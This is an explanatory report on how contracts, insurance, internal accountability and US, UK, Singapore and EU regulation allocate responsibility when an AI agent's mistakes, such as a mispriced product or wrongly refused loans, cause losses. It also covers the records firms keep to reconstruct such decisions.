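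### A €2 million pricing error

Suppose a retailer pays a vendor €100,000 a year for an agent that sets prices. One night the agent lists a €160 product at €60, and the retailer has to honour 20,000 orders. It would otherwise have sold the same stock at the right price, so it has lost 20,000 × €100 = €2 million. Each unit cost the retailer €130, so €1.4 million of the loss comes from selling below cost and €600,000 is profit it would have made.

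The table assumes that the retailer has proved that the vendor broke the contract and thereby caused the loss.

| Lost profit and revenue | Cap | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | €100,000 | €0 | €2 million |
| Recoverable | €100,000 | €100,000 | €1.9 million |
| Excluded | €1 million | €0 | €2 million |
| Recoverable | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| Recoverable | €3 million | €2 million | €0 |

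A retailer that negotiates a cap of ten years' fees but leaves the exclusion in place may have gained nothing, because the cap applies only to losses that the contract allows the retailer to claim.

The zeros depend on how a court or arbitrator classifies the loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists lost profit from a mispriced product among the losses that technology contracts typically exclude. The retailer could reply that it spent €1.4 million on the stock, so only the other €600,000 is lost profit. If that argument succeeded under the €100,000 cap, the retailer would recover €100,000. The argument is harder to make under terms like Anthropic's, which also list lost revenue, because the whole €2 million is revenue that the retailer failed to collect. But Anthropic's list follows the words "consequential, incidental, special, indirect", so the retailer could argue that it excludes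 only indirect lost revenue. It would be cheaper to settle the point in advance, with a clause that treats the difference between the approved price and the price charged as a direct loss.

The cap can also be lower early in the contract. If the retailer pays monthly and the error happens after three months, wording like OpenAI's limits its recovery to the €25,000 it has paid so far.

A higher cap is worth less than it appears from the table. Raising it from €100,000 to €1 million would let the retailer recover another €900,000 of a €2 million loss. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, the increase is worth an average of €9,000 a year. If the retailer also has only a one-in-three chance of proving that the vendor was at fault, that falls to €3,000. The retailer should still ask for the higher cap, especially if it couldn't survive a €2 million loss, but it shouldn't pay an extra €50,000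 a year for it. Clifford Chance expects customers to have a realistic chance of better terms when they pay substantial fees or commission a bespoke system, and less chance when they buy an off-the-shelf product.

### What a careful supplier must do

The retailer gets nothing unless the vendor broke a promise, and vendors usually make promises about how they work. In the UK, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business supplying a service to use reasonable care and skill. A UK legal briefing on Mondaq explains that a vendor can meet this standard by developing the agent with the care that is normal in the industry, even if the agent then gets something wrong.

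Many contracts replace the statutory duty with a promise to follow "good industry practice", which usually means the skill and care of a reasonably capable company in the same business. AI agents have no accepted standard yet, but Mondaq suggests good practice might include testing for invented answers before launch, starting with narrow tasks, keeping a log of incidents and telling users about known weaknesses. The standard should become stricter as testing methods improve.

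Both standards apply to the vendor's conduct, so neither guarantees that the agent will be accurate. A vendor that ran sensible tests and either fixed the faults it found or warned the retailer about them may have kept its promise even though its agent lost €2 million in one night. If the vendor skipped a test, the retailer faces the same difficulty as the bakery in proving that this caused the loss.

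Mondaq reports that vendors usually refuse to guarantee accuracy, and such a guarantee might not help the retailer much anyway. Suppose the vendor promises that 99.9% of prices will be correct. The agent sets 5,000 prices in a year and gets one wrong, which costs the retailer €2 million. The vendor has still kept its promise, because 99.98% of the prices were correct.

A promise about particular actions would protect the retailer better. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a schedule that lists what the agent may do, which systems it may use and when a person must approve an action. The advice is for vendors, who might otherwise be held responsible for anything their agents do, but a schedule can help the customer just as much. If it requires approval for price cuts above 20%, an unapproved cut from €160 to €60 is plainly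 a breach, whatever the industry practice. Ordinary code can enforce the limit, so the vendor can promise it without predicting what the model will do.

The contract will probably give the retailer duties too, such as supplying accurate data and having people check the agent's actions. A retailer that let the agent change prices overnight with nobody watching may itself have broken the contract. Mondaq recommends that customers refuse sole responsibility for oversight where oversight is impractical, and that they require the vendor to supply the approval steps and monitoring tools people would need to oversee the agent.

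### The vendor's argument for a cap

The vendor charges €100,000 whether its agent prices pencils or cars. It can't see how much stock a business holds, or whether anyone there checks the prices before shoppers see them. It may also know little about the model. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk*, vendors that build on another company's model argue that they buy access on standard terms, can't test every possible result, and may learn of model changes no earlier than anyone else. If such a vendor accepts a high liability cap, it may be unable to recover what it pays out from the model's developer.

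One faulty model update can also affect all of a vendor's customers at once. A vendor with 200 customers paying €100,000 each earns €20 million a year. If every customer suffered a €2 million pricing error in the same week, caps of one year's fees would limit the vendor's total liability to €20 million. Caps of €1 million per customer would allow claims of €200 million. Few vendors could pay that, so the higher cap might be worthless in such a case.

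The retailer replies that it has even less control over the model, since it can't inspect the training data, retrain the model or delay an update. The vendor chose the model, has a contract with the model's developer and charges for the combined product. *Agentic AI Supply Risk* points out that software companies once made an argument like the vendor's about failures at their cloud hosts. Customers objected that the companies had chosen those hosts, and over time the two sides agreed to share responsibility.

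The vendor has more influence over how often the agent makes mistakes, because it chooses the model, runs tests and builds in limits, but the retailer has more influence over how much those mistakes cost. It could have stopped sales after the first 500 orders and lost €50,000 instead of €2 million. A reasonable contract would set a high cap on the vendor's liability for breaking promises about things it controls, such as price limits, approval steps and logs, and a low cap for everything else. *Agentic AI Supply Risk* similarly recommends narrower promises backed by testing and remedies, and a right to leave the contract where the customer keeps the risk.

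### When the law overrides the contract

Courts do not enforce every exclusion. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If the contract is on the vendor's standard terms, or the claim is for negligence, the vendor must show that any limit on its liability for other losses was reasonable.

The closest precedent, *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), involves ordinary software. A program overstated a city's population, so the council set its local tax too low and initially lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, but the courts refused to apply the cap, partly because the supplier was the much stronger party and had £50 million of insurance. A small retailer facing a large vendor could make the same arguments, but English courts are less willing to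 interfere when two well-advised companies have negotiated a cap.

A vendor's choice of law can take away this protection. Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to business customers in the UK and the European Economic Area, and send disputes to arbitration in Dublin. Irish law also implies a duty of skill and care into contracts for services, but lets businesses agree to exclude that duty. A British retailer might be able to use the 1977 Act against a local vendor but not against Anthropic.

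Californian law applies to Anthropic's customers elsewhere. It does not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, but it gives businesses wide freedom to limit ordinary contract claims. US law is stricter about how companies change their terms. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) cites *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a Ninth Circuit decision on terms that a phone company added to its customer agreement. New terms bind customers only if they receive proper notice and agree, so a vendor that posts a harsher AI clause online without telling customers may be unable to rely on it.

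Judges may also read a clause narrowly. According to Mondaq, English courts are reluctant to interpret a contract so that a party's main obligation becomes a "mere declaration of intent". A vendor that sells an agent to set prices without supervision, but disclaims every price it sets, comes close to reducing its own main obligation to such a declaration. No court appears to have decided such a case yet.

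### Which insurance policies might pay

The retailer's insurance may not cover what the vendor doesn't. Insurers designed most business policies for injuries, thefts, security breaches or claims by clients, and none of these happened when the agent set the wrong price. The table compares that loss with the previous section's example, in which the bookkeeper's agent sent £20,000 to the wrong company. Individual policies vary.

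| Policy | What it usually covers | Retailer's €2 million | Bakery's claim against its bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation | No | No |
| Professional indemnity | Clients' claims over mistakes in professional work | No, because no client is claiming | Probably, unless it excludes AI |
| Cyber | Security breaches, and sometimes system failures | Probably not | Probably not |
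| Crime | Theft and fraud | No | No |

The vendor may have professional indemnity insurance, but that pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract caps the retailer's claim at €100,000, a €10 million policy is worth at most €100,000 to the retailer. A customer negotiating a higher cap could ask how much cover the vendor has and propose a cap that matches it.

Some insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, a US company whose ISO forms many insurers use as templates, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies from 1 January 2026. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) warns that banks may have lost insurance they were counting on. According to a Gallagher Re and MIT report it cites, US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025.

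For business errors, these exclusions matter less than the warning suggests, because general liability policies already rarely covered purely financial loss. They could hurt a retailer whose agent published a defamatory advertisement, but they don't affect the €2 million. An AI exclusion in a professional indemnity policy would matter much more, since that policy is the most likely to pay when a bookkeeper's agent misdirects a client's money. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion of this kind in 2025. A firm that gives client work to an agent should check its professional indemnity policy first.

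### Cover for an agent's performance

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI that performs badly. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered one, aiSure, since 2018. It covers a vendor's costs if the vendor's system falls short of the performance promised to customers. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI systems that perform worse than expected.

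Insurance based on average accuracy has the same weakness as a promise of 99.9% accuracy, because a single expensive error barely changes the average. If a policy pays only when accuracy falls below 95%, it will not pay when an agent gets one price in 5,000 wrong, however much that error costs. The retailer would need a policy that covers individual errors, including its own losses as well as claims by other people.

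To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often the agent will fail and how much each failure will cost. A 1% annual chance of losing €2 million costs an average of €20,000 a year, which is a fifth of the retailer's licence fee before the insurer adds anything for expenses and uncertainty. If the true chance is 3%, the average cost is €60,000 a year. As with the wholesaler's 300 clean invoices, a few hundred test cases can't establish whether the chance is 1% or 3%.

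An insurer can much more easily find out how large a loss could be. It can check whether the payment or sales system blocks a large price cut, and whether sales stop automatically after 500 orders. With the second control, the largest loss from this error is €50,000, and a 1% chance of it each year costs only €500 a year on average. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links its insurance to audits against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, which covers both safeguards and tests of the agent's behaviour.

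Like the vendor, insurers face the risk that one model fails for many customers at once. Fires in different towns are mostly independent, so premiums from many buildings can pay for the few that burn, but a thousand retailers using the same model could all claim after the same update. An insurer can limit this risk by capping its total payout for errors with a common cause, or by requiring notice before a customer changes models. The retailer should check its policy for both conditions, because a routine vendor update could otherwise leave it without cover.

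## Who inside a firm answers for an agent's decision, and what do regulators require?

Contracts and insurance divide a loss between companies. Somebody inside the deployer still has to answer for the decision, and managers disagree about who that should be. Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), a study by the University of Pennsylvania's business school and the research firm GBK Collective, asked who should be responsible when AI makes a consequential mistake. Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) gives the total sample as 1,416 people at US companies. More than 1,000 of them were business leaders, according to Entrepreneur, which reports the answers in round figures:

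| Who should answer for the mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About 25% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% |
| The company's risk team | About 25% |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

The three largest groups may all have a point, because the answer depends on what went wrong. When the electronics company put its flagship device on sale at 85% off, a marketing employee, a manager or a risk team could have prevented the mistake. The employee made an error in the prompt, the manager had presumably let that employee post prices without review, and apparently nobody had limited how far the agent could cut a price, which a risk team might have done.

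Many firms have not decided in advance who answers for an agent's decision. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior executives about this, they most often said they had never thought about it. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an account of the Bloomberg story in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, adds that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI carry out work only after a person approves it. Another 35% use it for drafts and suggestions, and 17% let it act alone with some monitoring. When something goes wrong, the person closest to the mistake will therefore often be whoever approved the work.

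### Owning the process, approving a payment and taking the blame

The owner of a process decides what the agent may do, what information it gets and when it must stop. An approver decides a single case within that setup. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoice software, told ITPro that the person who owns the process is accountable for a mistake, rather than the person closest to it.

Suppose the wholesaler's head of purchasing introduced the payment agent and chose what the clerk sees before approving a payment. The agent proposes to pay €4,800 for 100 units, of which only 90 arrived, and the clerk approves. The clerk should answer for the mistake if the screen showed the delivery record and there was time to read it. If the screen showed only the invoice and the order, which both listed 100 units, the clerk could not have seen that ten were missing, and the head of purchasing should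 answer for the design of the screen. The head of purchasing should also answer for the mistake if the clerk has to approve 200 payments in a seven-hour day, which leaves about two minutes for each.

The clerk may get the blame anyway, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made.

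Experiments suggest that people assign blame this way even without encouragement from an employer. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people judged a mistake with serious moral consequences. They assigned a person more of the responsibility when that person's partner was an AI system than when it was another human, even when judging themselves. A separate paper found that people received more blame for an AI system's mistakes simply because the system had a manual mode. An "approve" button could have a similar effect, although neither finding comes from a real dispute over a payment.

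Many IT managers expect to be blamed for agents their department didn't approve. Workato, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large US companies in May 2026. About three-quarters thought IT leaders would be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who would blame the vendor. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their company, according to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026). These answers are predictions, so they can't show who gets blamed in practice, and Workato benefits from the worry they express.

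A common remedy is to name one owner for each agent or workflow. In 2025, a third of enterprises did not have even one individual role accountable for AI, according to a Wharton survey cited in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. SmarterArticles objects that management guidance calling for a named owner can create another crumple zone, because the firm may choose an employee who did not design the system and has little power to stop it.

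The objection is a good reason to choose owners carefully. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that the owner must have the authority to change the workflow or suspend it. That is a workable test, but some firms could not pass it today. Of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed for EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.

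Responsibility also depends on who controls the budget. If the head of purchasing asks for an automatic delivery check and the finance director refuses to pay for it, the finance director has made the decision that let the €480 through. The firm should record who accepted that risk, so that responsibility doesn't fall by default on whoever is listed as the "owner".

### Model validation at US banks

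Banks have more experience than most firms in checking automated decisions, because they have used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses for decades. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of such models. The regulators expected each bank to review its models at least once a year, and to have them validated by people with some independence from the models' builders and users and enough influence in the bank to get the models changed. The guidance was not binding law, but bank examiners assessed banks against it.

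On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main parts of validation but lets their timing and depth vary with the model's importance. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The table shows how validation works for a credit-scoring model, and what the nearest equivalent might be for an agent that approves loans.

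| Part of validation | Credit-scoring model | Possible test for a lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: are the design, assumptions and data suitable? | Is a model built on salaried borrowers suitable for the self-employed? | Do the agent's instructions match the lending policy, and does it see the right documents? |
| Outcomes analysis: do the results match what happened? | The model predicted that 4% would default, and 6% did | Do experts agree with a random sample of approvals and refusals? |
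| Ongoing monitoring: does it still work as conditions change? | Have more applicants started to come from a new region? | Do its answers on reviewed cases change after a model update? |

US regulators do not ask for what is in the last column. A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The exclusion makes some sense, because the guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. An agent may read a contract, send an email and move money without estimating anything.

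The exclusion also means that the guidance can cover only part of a loan decision. Suppose an agent gets an applicant's default risk from a traditional scoring model, which correctly estimates it at 4%. The bank's policy allows loans up to a risk of 5%, but the agent reads an old policy with a limit of 3% and refuses the loan. The guidance covers the scoring model, which would pass validation, but not the agent, which made the mistake.

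Even for traditional models, a bank now faces no supervisory criticism just for departing from the guidance. It can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request collects views and would not itself create duties.

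Binding lending laws apply whatever software the bank uses. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that an agent declined the application is not specific enough. The bank in the example would have to work out that the agent had applied a 3% limit, and would then probably discover that the limit was wrong.

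### Reasonable steps by a named manager in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which is binding law, already requires banks and insurers to make named senior managers responsible for their main activities. If a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the responsible manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

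The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial services, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine whether such rules would still work as AI takes over more decisions. The FCA published the resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. Its seven recommendations to the FCA's board do not bind firms.

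Mills found the overall framework sound and did not propose a separate rulebook for AI, but he found that the framework came under strain as people handed over more of the work. The review uses five levels of human involvement, with the same names that Feng and colleagues use. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the conclusion that "evidencing accountability may become more complex" at the last two levels, approver and observer, although firms and individuals remain accountable.

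Suppose a lender's agent decides 10,000 applications a month and wrongly rejects 100 self-employed people because it misreads their tax returns. The head of lending gets a monthly report showing the overall approval rate and the share of borrowers in arrears. Neither figure changes noticeably, because the 100 rejections lower the approval rate by only one percentage point and people who were refused a loan can't fall behind on it.

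The firm must answer for how it treated those applicants. Whether the head of lending must also answer personally depends on the steps that manager took. Experts reviewing 300 random decisions each month would find about three of the errors on average. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, 10% of them are wrongly rejected, so experts who also reviewed 50 decisions on self-employed applicants would find about five more errors. Those five would share a cause, which would make the fault hard to miss.

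The law doesn't specify which of these reviews would be enough. Under FCA guidance on the regime, one factor is whether a manager delegated work to a suitable person and supervised it properly, but an AI agent is not a person with qualifications and a work record. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the review concluded that clearer guidance on reasonable steps, and tools for testing and monitoring AI, could make firms more confident about using advanced systems. The FCA planned to publish a guide to good and poor practice later in 2026.

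Mills also recommended that the FCA develop agents for its own use up to the approver level but not the observer level, so that human supervisors would keep the key decisions.

### Approval checkpoints in Singapore

Singapore's IMDA issued version 1.5 of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 20 May 2026. The framework gives more detailed advice on how firms should supervise agents, and it applies to any business, not just banks. It is voluntary and separate from the IMDA discussion paper on legal responsibility.

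IMDA advises firms to first decide whether a task suits an agent, based on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. It then advises them to set points at which a person must approve an action, especially a high-risk or irreversible one. For riskier actions, IMDA prefers fixed controls in the surrounding system over instructions in the agent's prompt.

Firms should also check whether the approvals work. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) reports that IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Hvizdalova told ITPro that people who approve 99% of an agent's proposals are probably acting as a rubber stamp, though a careful reviewer would approve just as many from a very reliable agent. Response times can be more revealing, because a clerk who approves a 12-page contract in four seconds has not read it. Both measures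 are easy to collect, but a firm still has to plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch.

The framework is less specific about who should answer for the agent. One of its four main aims is to make people "meaningfully accountable", and its first version, from January 2026, divided responsibilities among groups such as senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. This helps firms assign work, but it would not settle the disagreement in the Wharton survey, because it doesn't identify a person who can be called at any hour to stop an agent. A firm that follows the framework should also name a responsible person and a deputy for each agent.

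### Two EU rules on human involvement

Two EU laws affect who supervises an agent's decisions. The AI Act (2024) regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Agents that pay suppliers, order stock or assess loans to companies are not normally classed as high-risk.

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a lender could comply by having staff monitor an agent and step in when necessary, if that is adequate for the risk.

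These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is stricter about decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision, state their view,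 and contest the result.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who always clicks "approve". Under non-binding guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk with two minutes per case and no access to the underlying documents would probably not meet this standard.

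The EU's Court of Justice has applied the rule to credit scoring twice. In the first case, a German bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

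The ruling could apply to firms whose agents only make recommendations. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting 400 loan applications and the loan officer rejects all 400. The officer formally decided each case, but the lender drew strongly on the agent's recommendations. The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, so a court might treat a recommendation made within one firm differently. A lender would be safer if it could show that its officers examined the files and sometimes disagreed with the agent.

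In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it, but showing how the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

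An AI agent makes this kind of explanation harder to produce, since its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the decision. The lender could test the explanation by running the agent several times on the original application and several times with one detail changed. If the agent refuses the applicant in all 20 runs with a monthly income of €2,000 and approves the loan in 19 of 20 with €2,300, the lender has good evidence that income mattered. If it approves the loan in 8 of 20 runs with the original income, the refusal was partly due to chance, which is a more serious problem for the lender than how to explain it.

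The UK relaxed this rule in its own version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms there can make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and offer human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

### What each regime asks a firm to prove

| Regime | Legal status | What the firm or manager may have to show |
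|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (SR 26-2) | Non-binding, and excludes AI agents | For traditional models, that validation suits the model's risk |
| US Regulation B | Binding on lenders | The specific main reasons for refusing credit |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Binding on regulated financial firms | Who was responsible, and what steps that person took |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Where people must approve actions, and whether their oversight works |
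| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | That competent people can understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | That an exception allows the automated decision, and that the person can get an explanation and human review |

The UK regulator has to prove that a senior manager's steps were inadequate, while the GDPR requires the firm to demonstrate that it complied. In practice, a manager with no evidence of having taken any steps is in a weak position in either case.

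None of these regimes sets a maximum error rate. The AI Act comes closest by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. A lender could explain every refusal, name a responsible manager and train its reviewers well, and still turn away too many good borrowers, so compliance is poor evidence that an agent's decisions are correct.

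Most of the rules also don't apply to the wholesaler, because it is not a bank, its agent doesn't make decisions about individuals, and paying invoices isn't a high-risk use. If its shares were listed in the US, federal securities law would require it to keep accurate books and maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. A private European wholesaler would mainly have to satisfy its auditor, its insurer and perhaps a court hearing a compensation claim, all of which would want much the same records as a financial regulator.

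### Records that would prove it

A useful decision record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what the agent knew, what it did and who could have stopped it. The action logs that firms often keep cover only what the agent did. The table lists what a fuller record would include for an agent that decides on loans or payments.

| Record | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| Name of the owner, with dates and powers | Who could change or stop the agent when the mistake happened |
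| The agent's permitted actions, limits and escalation rules | What the firm had delegated |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy in use | Which system made the decision, and under which rule |
| Copies of the data and documents the agent saw | Whether the decision was reasonable on the information available |
| The decision, the main reasons and the action taken | What happened, and what the firm can tell the person affected |
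| The approver's name, screen, time taken and any changes | Whether the approval was a real review |
| Tests before launch and after each change | Whether the owner had grounds to trust the agent |
| Sample reviews, planted errors, complaints and corrections | Whether the checks kept working |
| Risks raised, and who accepted or refused a remedy | Whether responsibility lies above the named owner |

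The copies of what the agent saw matter because the company's database can change after the decision. They are easy to neglect because they seem to duplicate the database. If the warehouse corrects its count from 100 to 90 on Tuesday, anyone who investigates Monday's payment will see 90 and conclude that the agent ignored it. A copy saved on Monday would show that the agent had the wrong figure and that the error began in the warehouse.

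A log entry such as "approved by clerk, 14:32" makes the clerk look responsible. If the firm also keeps a copy of what the clerk saw on screen, an investigator can see, for example, that it showed the invoice and the order but not the delivery record. This protects the clerk from blame for something they could not have known, and it gives the head of purchasing a reason to fix the screen before anyone complains.

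Firms must also decide how long to keep these records. When the AI Act's duties start, deployers of high-risk systems will generally have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. US lenders must keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. In England, people usually have six years to bring a claim for breach of contract or negligence, so a firm that deletes its logs after six months may have to defend a decision that it can no longer reconstruct. But under the GDPR, a firm may not keep personal data for longer than it needs them. A lender could reasonably keep the full record of a disputed or unusually large decision for six years, and remove personal details from the records of routine decisions once the shorter legal periods have passed.
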